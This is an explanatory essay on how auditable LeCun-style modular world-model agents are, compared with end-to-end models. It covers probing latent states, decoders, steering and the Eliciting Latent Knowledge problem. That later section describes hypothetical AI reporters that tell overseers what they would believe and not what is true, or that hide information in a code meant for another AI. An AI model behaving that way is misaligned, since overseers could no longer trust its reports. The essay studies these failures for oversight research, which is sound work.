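# Auditing AI built from a world model, a cost and a planner, compared with end-to-end models

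## The two designs and the claim that one is easier to audit

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. One way to build an agent is to train a single large neural network that turns inputs directly into outputs, as the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT do. Another way is to combine a part that predicts what an action would lead to, a part that scores the predicted outcomes, and a search procedure that looks for the actions with the best score. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of this second approach. He quit as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and started a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026).

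LeCun argues for the modular design mainly on grounds of capability. He thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A different argument for the design concerns oversight. If prediction, goals and search are in separate modules, a person checking the system can examine them one at a time and repair the one at fault, whereas a single network has no separate parts to examine. The obvious worry is that most of the modules are also neural networks, and a narrow job doesn't by itself make a network readable.

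### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is one network that its developers train as a whole, without assigning any part of it to prediction, goals or planning. Developers first train a language model to guess the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the guesses. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples and ratings of the behaviour they want. To make it an agent, they add software that gives it a task and the latest observations and carries out the commands it returns.

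Suppose an end-to-end model controls a robot arm that has to move a full cup of coffee from the edge of a counter to a tray. The model takes camera images and the instruction as input and outputs a movement command. To do this, it may well compute where the cup is and what would happen if the arm tilted it. But no designer decided where in the weights those computations should happen, so an engineer who wants to inspect them has to find them first.

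*World Models*, LeCun's (2026) slides for a lecture at Brown University, describes language-model agents as systems that map a state to an action with "no reasoning, no way to imagine the effect of actions". That is too strong for current language models, which write a chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes the answer or action) in which a reader can often find predictions and plans. The criticism still applies to their structure, since no component of the network is dedicated to planning and nothing in the design guarantees that the written reasoning is the computation behind the action.

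### LeCun's modular proposal

The standard description of the alternative to end-to-end models is LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun does not claim to have originated the ideas in it. Optimal control engineers have, since the 1950s, used models that predict the next state from the current state and an action. LeCun's contribution is to combine the ideas into a design with six modules.

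The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. Its output is a latent representation, a long list of numbers in which the network encodes that state. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a recent robot system from Meta, turns every patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a camera image into 1,664 numbers. No number has a label such as "height of the cup".

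The world model is trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. It also estimates what the sensors miss, such as how full a cup is when the camera sees only its side. LeCun uses the term for something that allows an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", as AP quotes him. Other developers use it for systems that generate video of imaginary places, but his slides list video generators among the things a world model should not be.

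The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun thinks of as discomfort, so lower is better. The number is the sum of an intrinsic cost, which designers set and training does not change, and the output of a critic, which is trained to estimate future intrinsic cost. For the coffee robot, the intrinsic cost might rise with the force on the gripper and with liquid on the counter, while the critic might give a high number to a cup that is starting to lean, before anything has spilled.

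The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states with their costs, and the critic learns from those records. The configurator sets up the other modules for each task, for instance by changing the weight of each cost term. LeCun gives it executive control over the other modules, which makes it awkward to audit.

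LeCun prefers to train world models with the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns two moments from a recording into latent representations, a predictor estimates the later one from the earlier one and the action in between, and training reduces the prediction error. The system never has to generate the future image, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact curl of steam over the coffee. But an encoder that gave every image the same numbers would make prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and the training objective needs something more to keep the representations informative.

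Predicting in latent space is also much faster. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier robot model from Meta, and about 4 minutes when done by generating pixels under comparable conditions. The tradeoff, which the survey also notes, is that the JEPA approach produces no readable picture of what it predicts, a serious drawback for an auditor.

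### One planning cycle

Here is how the parts work together on the coffee cup, following the steps in LeCun's paper.

1. Encode. The perception module turns the camera image x into a state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. Propose. The planner puts forward a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], a[2]: say, grip, move across, lower.
3. Predict. The world model computes s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It takes the present state and the proposed grip and produces the state after the grip, then feeds that prediction back in with the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
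4. Score. The cost module computes C(s[t]) for each predicted state and adds the numbers up.
5. Improve. The planner changes the actions so that the total falls, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until it stops falling.
6. Act. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, then takes a new image and starts again.
7. Store. The memory records states and costs for later training of the critic.

In a made-up example, a kettle stands between the cup and the tray, and the planner compares two routes.

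| Route | C(s[1]), after the grip | C(s[2]), halfway | C(s[3]), at the tray | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight across | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Up and over the kettle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Both routes end equally well, but the planner rejects the straight one because the world model predicts contact with the kettle halfway, and the cost module gives that state a bad score. After gripping the cup, the robot takes a new image and uses it to replan the remaining steps. Control engineers call this model-predictive control.

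In step 5, if every module is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a slight change in each action would raise or lower the total, and adjust the actions accordingly. This works poorly when a small change in an action can abruptly change the outcome, such as whether a cup stays up or tips over, and LeCun allows other kinds of search in those cases. Zholus and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats.

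The steps above are simplified in two ways that matter later. First, the world is not fully predictable, so LeCun wants a world model that can produce several possible futures for the same action (the cup slips or it does not), whereas RoboJEPA predicts only one. Second, planning is slow, so he also provides for a compiled policy, a network that learns to copy the planner's choices and then acts without planning. When the compiled policy is used, the system skips steps 2 to 5.

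### What an auditor needs

Auditability here means how well an outsider with access to a system can read its state and aims, foresee its actions, trace its failures to their causes, and correct it. For the coffee robot, reading means identifying where the system represents the cup as being and which outcomes it scores as bad. Foreseeing means knowing which route the arm will take before it moves, including in kitchens where nobody has tried the robot. Tracing a failure means finding what inside the system caused a spill. Correcting means changing the system to prevent that kind of spill without making anything else worse.

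Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. An engineer with long experience of a system may be able to predict its behaviour without being able to read anything inside it. A team may correct a fault by retraining on a thousand examples of full cups and never learn what caused it. Because a design can do well on one ability and badly on another, calling it simply "transparent" or "opaque" leaves out most of what an auditor would want to know.

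All four abilities also require access to weights, code and logs, which is a legal and commercial matter. A company can refuse that access whatever it has built. Zholus and colleagues released all of RoboJEPA's model checkpoints with the training and deployment code. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that a university institute in Abu Dhabi did much the same in November 2026 for a world model that predicts in video form. Another developer could build either system and publish nothing, and developers of language models also differ in how much they publish.

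Architecture somewhat affects what a developer could disclose. The maker of a modular robot could give a regulator the cost function and the logs of every plan while keeping the world model's weights private. The maker of an end-to-end robot could share inputs, outputs and perhaps a chain of thought, but disclosing more would mean sharing the whole network. I think this advantage of the modular design is limited, because a regulator with the plan logs but not the world model could not check the predictions in the logs.

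### The claim at its strongest

LeCun's slogan is about control. In a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he adds that language models rely on fine-tuning. He reasons that fine-tuning makes good behaviour more likely but does not rule out bad behaviour, while a planner has to satisfy its objectives every time it acts. Those objectives include guardrail costs, which are terms meant to keep the planner away from forbidden states. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* repeats his remark to Newsweek that you can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

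That guarantee is limited because the planner minimises the cost of predicted states, not actual ones. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will clear the kettle, the system works as designed and still spills the coffee.

Control is also different from auditability, which needs its own argument. The best one starts from the fact that plans are explicit. Before the arm moves, the computer holds a list of actions, the predicted state after each one, and a cost for each state. An auditor can save that record or block any plan that passes through a forbidden state. The auditor can also substitute a different action and rerun the world model to see what the system predicts would have happened. With an end-to-end model, an engineer can change the input and watch the command change, but the network has no separate place where it must represent the command's expected outcome.

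The next premise is that the world model only predicts. It is trained only to match what actually happened, so an auditor can test it without any view about goals, for example by moving the arm and comparing the result with the prediction. A language model that developers have fine-tuned on human ratings has learned both accuracy and pleasing the raters in the same weights, and the two are hard to separate. However, the premise depends on keeping the training signals separate, which the 2022 paper does not require. LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model and the perception module "for planning, reasoning, and learning". If designers use it for learning, the world model could drift towards predictions that lower the cost.

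The last premise is that the robot's aims are all in one place, the cost module. The planner has no other source of preferences, so people can find out what the robot is meant to pursue by reading that module and change it by editing the module. LeCun insists that the intrinsic part of the cost stay immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He also counts it as a strength that designers state an objective and let the planner work out how to reach it, because the agent can then adapt when conditions change. But this also makes auditing harder, because someone who has read every cost term still has to run the planner to learn what the robot will do.

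If all three premises hold, the cause of a spill is fairly easy to trace. If the log shows that the system predicted an upright cup and the camera then recorded a tipped one, the fault lies in perception or prediction. If the system predicted a tipped cup and gave it a low cost, the fault lies in the cost function. If a safer plan with a lower total cost was available, the search failed to find it.

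The predicted states are hard to audit because they are latent representations. An engineer can read the actions, which come in units such as centimetres and degrees, and the cost, which is one number. But an auditor can see that the route over the kettle has a total cost of 6 without being able to see that the kettle is the reason. Optimists can reply that a network that only makes predictions should be easier to decode than one that does everything. Pessimists can answer that whatever the agent has learned about the world has to be in the world model, so this module grows along with the agent's abilities. LeCun himself calls it the most complex piece of the architecture. On that view, separating the modules concentrates most of the opacity in the world model, which helps an auditor somewhat, but much less than the claim suggests.

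Even if the modules were readable, it would still be unclear whether anyone can write a cost whose minimum is the behaviour people want.

### What AMI Labs has claimed and released

AMI Labs says it aims to build AI systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses and promises open publications and open source. It does not promise on its home page that the systems can be inspected, so the claim that they are easier to audit remains an inference from their design.

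In March 2026 LeCun told Wired that AMI would release its first models "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By 12 October its output was still research. French Tech Journal's tracker, *AMI + JEPA* (2026), notes that most earlier papers by team members had ties to previous employers such as Meta, and treats a paper from that month as the clearest AMI work so far. It also credits AMI with RoboJEPA, but the RoboJEPA paper lists Meta's research laboratory and three Canadian institutions as affiliations, and its code is in Meta's repository. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior researchers, has since joined AMI, which may explain the error.

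The October paper is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). All five authors, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation, and the code is public. *H-JEPA* stacks several world models, each with its own latent space. Each level predicts farther ahead than the one below it, and the states it predicts become subgoals for that lower level. For the coffee robot, an upper level might predict "cup above the tray" and a lower level would work out the arm movements. On Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, with less planning computation. The three-level model did poorly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly.

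The paper's evidence for real robots is thinner. Zhang and colleagues used DROID, a collection of recordings in which people steer robot arms remotely, and measured how closely the planned paths followed the human ones. They did not run the plans on a physical robot, which they name as a next step. When they trained the model with only the prediction objective and the usual protection against collapse, planning performance on DROID was zero. The background in each recording was easy to predict and the arm was not, so the encoder kept the background and discarded information about the arm. They fixed this by adding a training term that forces the model to recover the action from two successive states. A world model that only predicts may therefore fail to represent the things an auditor cares about.

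Zholus and colleagues trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 robot platforms, then used them to plan towards a single goal image in more than 50,000 episodes, some simulated and some on physical robots. Larger models were better at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real arm. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed. The error of the world model's predictions on recorded data correlated strongly with planning success, which is decent evidence that an outsider can learn something about the whole agent by testing the world model separately. The correlation describes averages, however, and can't be used to predict which particular plan will fail.

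The evidence supports one part of the claim, that a separate world model and planner can produce explicit plans that work in simulation and for simple manipulation. The goals in these experiments are much simpler than those in LeCun's proposal. In both papers the planner minimises the distance to a goal image or a subgoal, and the planning objectives contain no guardrail term or trained critic. Anyone can understand a goal given as a photograph of the cup on the tray, but the encoder determines what counts as close to that photograph, and its outputs are unlabelled numbers.

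## Reading what the world model represents

The coffee robot's log contains a predicted state for every step of every route it considered, but an auditor has to decode those states to understand them. Several research groups worked on this in 2026, mostly with small models in simulated worlds, where software tracks the true position of every object. They can decode positions well, but rotation, speed and hidden properties such as friction are harder. Even an accurate reading doesn't show whether the planner acted on that information.

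### Why a JEPA cannot show its predictions

A world model that generates images has a decoder, a network that turns a latent representation back into a picture, so an engineer can see what the model predicts. A JEPA has no decoder, since its training never requires an image as output. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), a JEPA's knowledge of the world lies in the geometry of its latent space, meaning which states are near which others.

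The individual numbers have no meaning of their own either. Take LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained directly on camera images. It turns each image into 192 numbers, and its training objective has two terms:

L = ‖ŝ[t+1] − s[t+1]‖² + λ · G(s)

Here ŝ[t+1] is the predicted next state, s[t+1] is the state that the encoder computes from the real next image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty G. The penalty prevents collapse by growing when the latent states stop following a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. If an engineer rotated the whole latent space, replacing every s with R·s for some fixed rotation R, the prediction error would stay the same because rotation doesn't change distances. The penalty would also stay the same, because a bell shape with equal spread in every direction looks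 the same after rotation. Training therefore doesn't favor storing the height of the cup in a single number, such as number 17, and the height will usually be a mixture of many numbers.

### What a generated picture proves

An auditor can recognise a tipped cup in a predicted frame without using statistics. But the frame may contain detail that the planner never uses. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by imagining the results of their actions, has an image decoder but learns its behaviour from latent states. The decoded image can show the pattern on the kitchen tiles sharply even if the pattern has no influence on the robot's choice, and it might not show a predicted grip force that decides that choice.

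The decoder can also add detail that isn't in the latent state. If the latent state records only that there is a kettle to the left, a decoder trained on thousands of kitchens can still draw a handle, a spout and a shadow, because it has learned what kettles usually look like. An auditor who sees that the handle points away from the cup can't tell whether the world model predicted this or the decoder drew a typical kettle.

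Engineers can train a decoder for a JEPA after the fact, and it has the same weakness. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sub-JEPA* to compare LeWorldModel with their own variant on a simple navigation task. They gave each model three real frames, let it predict 20 steps from the actions alone, and decoded the predictions into images. The early images were accurate, but in the later ones LeWorldModel's scene drifted and became distorted, more so than the variant's. A bad image could come from a bad prediction or from a decoder that has never seen such a latent state. One way to tell which is to decode the real later frame as well. If the decoder draws the real frame properly and the predicted one badly, the error is probably in the prediction.

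A decoder that produces words is riskier, because a language model attached to an encoder can write fluent, accurate descriptions from its own knowledge of language even if the encoder's representations contain very little. Liu (2026) calls this the attribution problem in *Probing the Latent World*. A caption such as "the cup stays upright" may be correct only because cups usually do. The more prior knowledge an attached component has, the weaker its output is as evidence about the world model, which is a good reason to start with a readout that has almost none.

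### How to probe a world model

A probe is a small model that learns to read one named quantity out of the latent state. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the encoder. The engineers stop all training of the world model, so that the measurement can't change it.
2. Collect labelled states. They pair each image's latent state z with the true value y of the quantity they want to read, such as the height of the cup. A simulator supplies y directly. A real robot needs joint sensors, a motion-tracking system or somebody with a ruler.
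3. Split by episode. An episode is one continuous recording, and neighbouring frames in it look almost identical. If some went into the training set and others into the test set, a probe could do well by memory. So whole episodes go to one side or the other.
4. Train a linear probe. It computes ŷ = w·z + b, a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant. Ridge regression, the common method, chooses the weights w that minimise the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights.
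5. Train a non-linear probe, normally a neural network with one or two small layers. If it does much better than the linear probe, the information is in the latent state in a more tangled form.
6. Report the error and R² on the test episodes.

R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. Suppose the cup's true heights in four test images are 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm, and the probe reads 4, 8, 22 and 26. The squared errors add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. The squared distances from the average, 15 cm, add up to 500. So R² = 1 − 40/500 = 0.92. A probe that always answered 15 would score 0, and a probe that did worse than that would have a negative score.

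### A worked example on the Cube task

Cube is a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a goal position. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) probed LeWorldModel on this task and compared it with PhyLatent, their modified version. They trained a ridge regression probe to predict the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the opening and contact of the gripper, and the position and rotation of the cube. They used at most 12,000 samples, with 70% of the episodes for training and 30% for testing, and repeated the split three times. They then varied how many of the training labels the probe received.

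| Share of training labels | R², LeWorldModel | R², PhyLatent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.87 |

With 1% of the labels, at most about 120 images, the probe on LeWorldModel explains only a quarter of the variance. With 5% of the labels it explains 63%, and then the curve flattens. Going from 25% of the labels to all of them adds less than 2 percentage points. More labels would therefore not recover the missing quarter of the variance with this kind of probe. Either LeWorldModel doesn't encode that information or it encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

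An R² of 0.74 leaves a typical error of about half the natural spread of the quantity, because √(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.51. If the cup's height normally varied by 10 cm around its average, the reading would typically be off by about 5 cm. That might be accurate enough for someone signing off on a robot to tell whether the cup is on the counter or in the air, but not whether it will clear the kettle by a centimetre.

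PhyLatent scored higher because Zeng and colleagues trained its world model with state labels from the simulator. They treat its probe score as a measure of how easily a probe can decode the state, not as independent proof that the method works. R² for the hand's position and rotation rose from 0.65 to 0.98, but R² for the cube's rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, even though the training labels included the cube.

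### Positions are easy, rotation and speed are not

Zhao and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) probed it on Cube in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*. Both groups report the Pearson correlation r between the probe's readings and the true values. Squaring r gives the largest R² the readings could reach after rescaling, so an r of 0.9 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.81.

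| Quantity read from LeWorldModel | Task | r, linear probe | r, non-linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent position | PushT | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| Block position | PushT | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | PushT | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gripper state | Cube | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gripper yaw (rotation about the vertical) | Cube | 0.11 or less | 0.11 or less |
| Gripper velocity | Cube | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The two rotation rows differ sharply. On PushT, a small neural network reads the block's angle almost perfectly, but on Cube the gripper's yaw is practically unreadable, with at most about 1% of its variance explained. This may be because the T-shaped block's angle affects what happens next whenever the agent pushes it, whereas the gripper's yaw is a small visual detail in a three-dimensional scene and seldom changes the outcome. The images do contain the information, since yaw can be read with an r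 of about 0.5 from the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder from Meta that was never trained on this task. When Yan and colleagues trained the world model with the robot's own joint readings as extra targets, r reached 0.98.

Speed is hard to read from a single latent state because a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Yan and colleagues therefore gave their velocity probes two consecutive latent states, but the probes still explained only about a fifth of the variance in gripper velocity. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found that one cause is how far ahead the model has to predict, which designers can control. In one set of runs, a model that predicted only the next frame gave an R² of 0.30 for velocity, while a model that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead gave 0.64. A small difference in speed barely changes the next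 frame but moves an object noticeably over 16 steps, so training a model to predict only the next frame does little to make it represent speed.

Tan and colleagues went on to properties that no single image can reveal. In their simulated world, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, in drag (how quickly they slow down) and in stiffness (how hard they push back). To know what a probe could hope for, they trained a separate network to estimate each property from the raw sensor data. On recordings dominated by contact, it recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.78 and drag with 0.41. The probes on the world models did much worse:

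- A model that received camera images and touch readings but predicted only latent states had an R² for stiffness of −0.01, about as good as guessing.
- A model that received only images but had to predict the touch readings reached 0.43.
- A model that both received and predicted touch and the finger's motion reached 0.50.
- For drag, none of these models exceeded 0.14.

So giving a world model a sensor doesn't ensure that the sensor's information can be read out of the model later. The model keeps what helps it predict its targets, and stiffness hardly changes where an object goes. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues' failed run on robot recordings, the model kept the background and lost the arm. A regulator could help auditors by asking a developer to include safety-relevant quantities, such as contact force, among the prediction targets.

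Training a world model to be more readable can make it worse at planning. When Zeng and colleagues added only the state labels to LeWorldModel's training, planning success on Cube rose from 70% to 81%, but on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, it fell from 82% to 67%. Their full method, with four further training terms, avoided the drop. Whether a developer can avoid such a drop seems to depend on the task and on a good deal of tuning.

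Tan and colleagues also tested real robot recordings from the RH20T dataset. Probes predicted the current force with an R² of 0.88 from the model that received and predicted force, and −0.16 from the model that received force but predicted only latent states. But an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91. A network with random weights preserves much of its input in a scrambled but recoverable form, so a high score can mean only that the quantity was among the inputs. Without this comparison, a probe result is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

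The result of a probe also depends on which layer the engineers examine. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed video models layer by layer. In every model they tested, speed and acceleration were readable in the earliest layers, but direction of motion became readable only about a third of the way through. An auditor who probed an early layer would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent which way the cup was moving.

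### Readable does not mean used

A probe shows that information is present in the latent state, but the planner may not use it. Tan and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model's forecasts change with a property as much as they should. They varied the drag in the simulator and compared the slope of the forecast with the slope of the actual outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast changes with drag as much as the outcome does, and a ratio of 0 means that it does not change with drag.

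How easily drag could be read from a model did not show how accurately its forecasts accounted for drag. The model that received and predicted all the sensor streams allowed only a weak reading of drag, yet its forecast glide distances shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, a ratio of 1.04. Another model, trained with extra targets that made drag easy to read, allowed an almost perfect reading during glides, but it predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. If that model controlled the coffee robot, an auditor would read "sticky surface" and expect a pushed cup to stop early, with no warning that the planner was using forecasts of a longer slide.

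Results for mass were similar but weaker. The extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48. The predicted effect of a push had depended on mass almost not at all, and now showed about a quarter of the correct dependence, but its error did not shrink.

The structure of planners that minimise a distance in latent space, as LeWorldModel's does, gives a reason to expect this. A probe uses only the direction in the latent state that best matches the labelled quantity, while the planner adds up the squared differences along all 192 directions, including those that encode the lighting or nothing in particular. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on Cube. For each reference image, they took one physically similar state and one physically very different state, and counted how often the latent space put the different one at least as close to the reference. With LeWorldModel this happened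 in 45.5% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The training terms in PhyLatent reduced it to 32.8%.

This test is harsher than the planner's real job, because it compares states from different recordings and rescales the latent states. The planner compares outcomes that start from the same place, without rescaling. LeWorldModel still solved about 70% of the Cube episodes. But Zeng and colleagues also found a case in which the ranking went wrong during planning. The chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while another plan that the search had already considered brought it to within 1.5 cm. When they ran both plans in the simulator and encoded the final images, the failed outcome got a lower cost (207) than the successful one (345). A position probe might have read both outcomes correctly even though the cost ranked them in the wrong order.

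The probes in these studies were also tested mostly on latent states encoded from real images. An auditor checking a plan has to probe predicted states, which may differ from encoded ones, particularly when an adversarial plan scores well only because the prediction is wrong. At a minimum, the auditor should test the probe on predictions whose real outcomes are known.

### Editing a latent quantity

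An engineer can directly test whether the system uses a quantity by changing it in the latent state and rerunning the planner. For the coffee robot, the engineer would find the direction that encodes the kettle's position and shift the state along it as if the kettle had moved 20 cm to the left. If the planner then chose the straight route, the kettle's position would be part of the reason for the detour. If the plan stayed the same, the probe would have found a quantity that the planner doesn't rely on.

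Researchers have started to do this with video models. Joseph and colleagues intervened on the physical quantities they had located. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), by another team, builds on their work with VideoMAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. The team kept the weights fixed and used concept activation vectors to edit the internal representations as the model ran. A concept activation vector is the direction in the latent space that separates examples with some property, such as leftward motion, from examples without it. VideoMAE is not a JEPA and does not choose actions, so an auditor cannot learn from either project whether such an edit would change a plan.

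Two experiments on JEPA world models come closer. Zeng and colleagues added random noise to every state that the model predicted during planning on Cube. PhyLatent's success rate stayed between 67% and 73% at every noise level, which suggests that small random errors in the latent state do little harm. But the noise didn't target any particular quantity, so the result doesn't identify what the planner relies on.

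Tan and colleagues froze a trained world model, attached new prediction heads, and gave some of these heads the true mass, drag and stiffness of the object. Heads that learned to predict the future latent state hardly improved when they received the true values. Heads that learned to predict the difference an action makes had much lower error (0.19 against 0.34), even without the true values. In this setting, the choice of prediction target limited accuracy more than the content of the representation did. An auditor who blamed a bad forecast on missing information about the mass would probably be wrong about the cause.

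### Quantities nobody thought to label

Probes can only find quantities that someone has thought to look for. If the coffee robot's world model tracks something its engineers never considered, such as how close a person's elbow is to the robot's arm, their probes will miss it, even though the planner may rely on it.

Liu tried to read a JEPA without such a list. He froze the encoder of V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, and trained a vector quantiser on its outputs. A vector quantiser keeps a small codebook of typical latent vectors and replaces each new vector with the number of the nearest entry, so a video becomes a sequence of symbols from 1 to 8. Liu did not assign meanings to the symbols in advance. He then compared the symbols for pairs of action categories that differ in grasp angle, object shape or motion timing.

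The symbol frequencies differed in all three comparisons, and differences this large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 10,000. But the effect was small. A symbol carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category, which Liu compares with a theoretical maximum of 3 bits for an alphabet of eight symbols. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because telling two categories apart takes only 1 bit. Even on that scale, a symbol provides at most about 12% of the information needed to identify a clip's category.

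Liu interprets the overlap as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned the physical structure that the actions share. It could equally mean that eight symbols are too few to capture the differences, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Liu also argues that anything the symbols reveal must come from the encoder, because the quantiser has no labels to learn from. This argument is mostly right and is the method's main attraction, though he acknowledges that the size of the codebook and the way it forms clusters affect the result. Someone still has to label the symbols by watching the videos behind each symbol and deciding what they have in common. And since Liu used whole action categories as stand-ins for physical properties, a symbol might follow a category's typical background instead of the grasp.

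### Eliciting latent knowledge

The probes above used labels from a simulator or from sensors, so the researchers knew the right answer without relying on the camera. A harder problem arises when the only labels come from people looking at what the system shows them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

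They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. Cameras watch the vault, and an AI controls its doors, robots and alarms, which are too complicated for a person to follow. The AI's predictor takes the current camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the resulting video. Its planner searches for the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. This is close to LeCun's design, with human judgement of the video in place of the cost module.

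Now suppose that one sequence of actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, so this plan would score as well as one that protects the diamond. To predict the video accurately, however, the predictor may have to model the theft and the photograph. If so, the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its latent state, and the problem is to extract it.

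An obvious approach is to train a reporter, a network that takes the predictor's latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Engineers train it on cases that people understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

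| Situation | Where the diamond is | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet night | In the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Stolen | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with a photograph | Stolen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters agree with the human labels on the first two rows, so training on those rows can't favour either one. They differ only when people are wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct label. If the training data includes some thefts with photographs, people will label them "yes", and training will favour the human simulator.

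A JEPA doesn't predict video, but the human simulator problem remains, because the simulator only needs a latent state with enough information to work out what a person would believe. The planner has a similar weakness. A robot that minimises the latent distance to a photograph of a cup on a tray could satisfy its goal if someone held that photograph in front of the camera, since the encoder would produce the same latent state.

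This risk is small for today's robot models. An engineer can check the cup's position with a ruler, and a linear probe is too simple to imitate a person's reasoning. The probe could learn to report what a person would believe, instead of what is true, only if the world model already represented people's beliefs, which is unlikely for a network trained to predict the movements of a block. The risk would be greater for a world model trained on large amounts of video of people, and for questions whose answers cannot be checked independently, such as whether a treatment plan is working or only improving the readings on the monitor.

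### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues judge a training method by its worst case. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible world in which the method produces a human simulator. One plausible story is enough to reject the method, even if it would work with most real networks.

Giving people more time, more sensors and AI assistants that explain what is happening improves their labels, for example by making it easier to tell a photograph of a diamond from a real one. But the reporter could still learn to simulate these better-informed people, and it would then fail on anything that even they wouldn't understand.

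Other proposals add a training penalty meant to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. One penalizes complexity, since a simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret videos. But the predictor may describe the world in terms very different from ours, such as the motion of atoms, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Translating from those terms could then be more complicated than imitating a person. Another penalizes computing time, since the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning. This fails if the translation takes a lot of computation and the person's reasoning takes little.

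They also consider checking which parts of the predictor a reporter depends on. A human simulator should depend on the predicted video, and a direct translator on the events that cause it. The counterexample is a human simulator that starts from those events, works out what a person would see, and then simulates that person. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers are useful to a second AI, because "the diamond looks fine" does not help an AI predict what the thief will do next. But the reporter could tell people only what they would have believed anyway, and hide the useful information in its choice of words, using a code the second AI understands.

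Whether these counterexamples should worry an auditor depends on how seriously they take the worst case. Nobody has shown that networks tend to learn human simulators, and the counterexamples often require an unusual combination of circumstances. But an auditor who relies on a reporter has no obvious way to notice that it has become a human simulator, because its answers would look right in every case that people can check.

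### Experimental tests

The experiments so far use language models, because researchers can easily make them produce answers that differ from what they represent. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched the latent space for a direction that behaves like truth, in that it gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The method needs no human labels, and across six models it was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features satisfy the same condition. In one experiment the method found the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the truth, a worrying result because it is close to what a human simulator would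 do.

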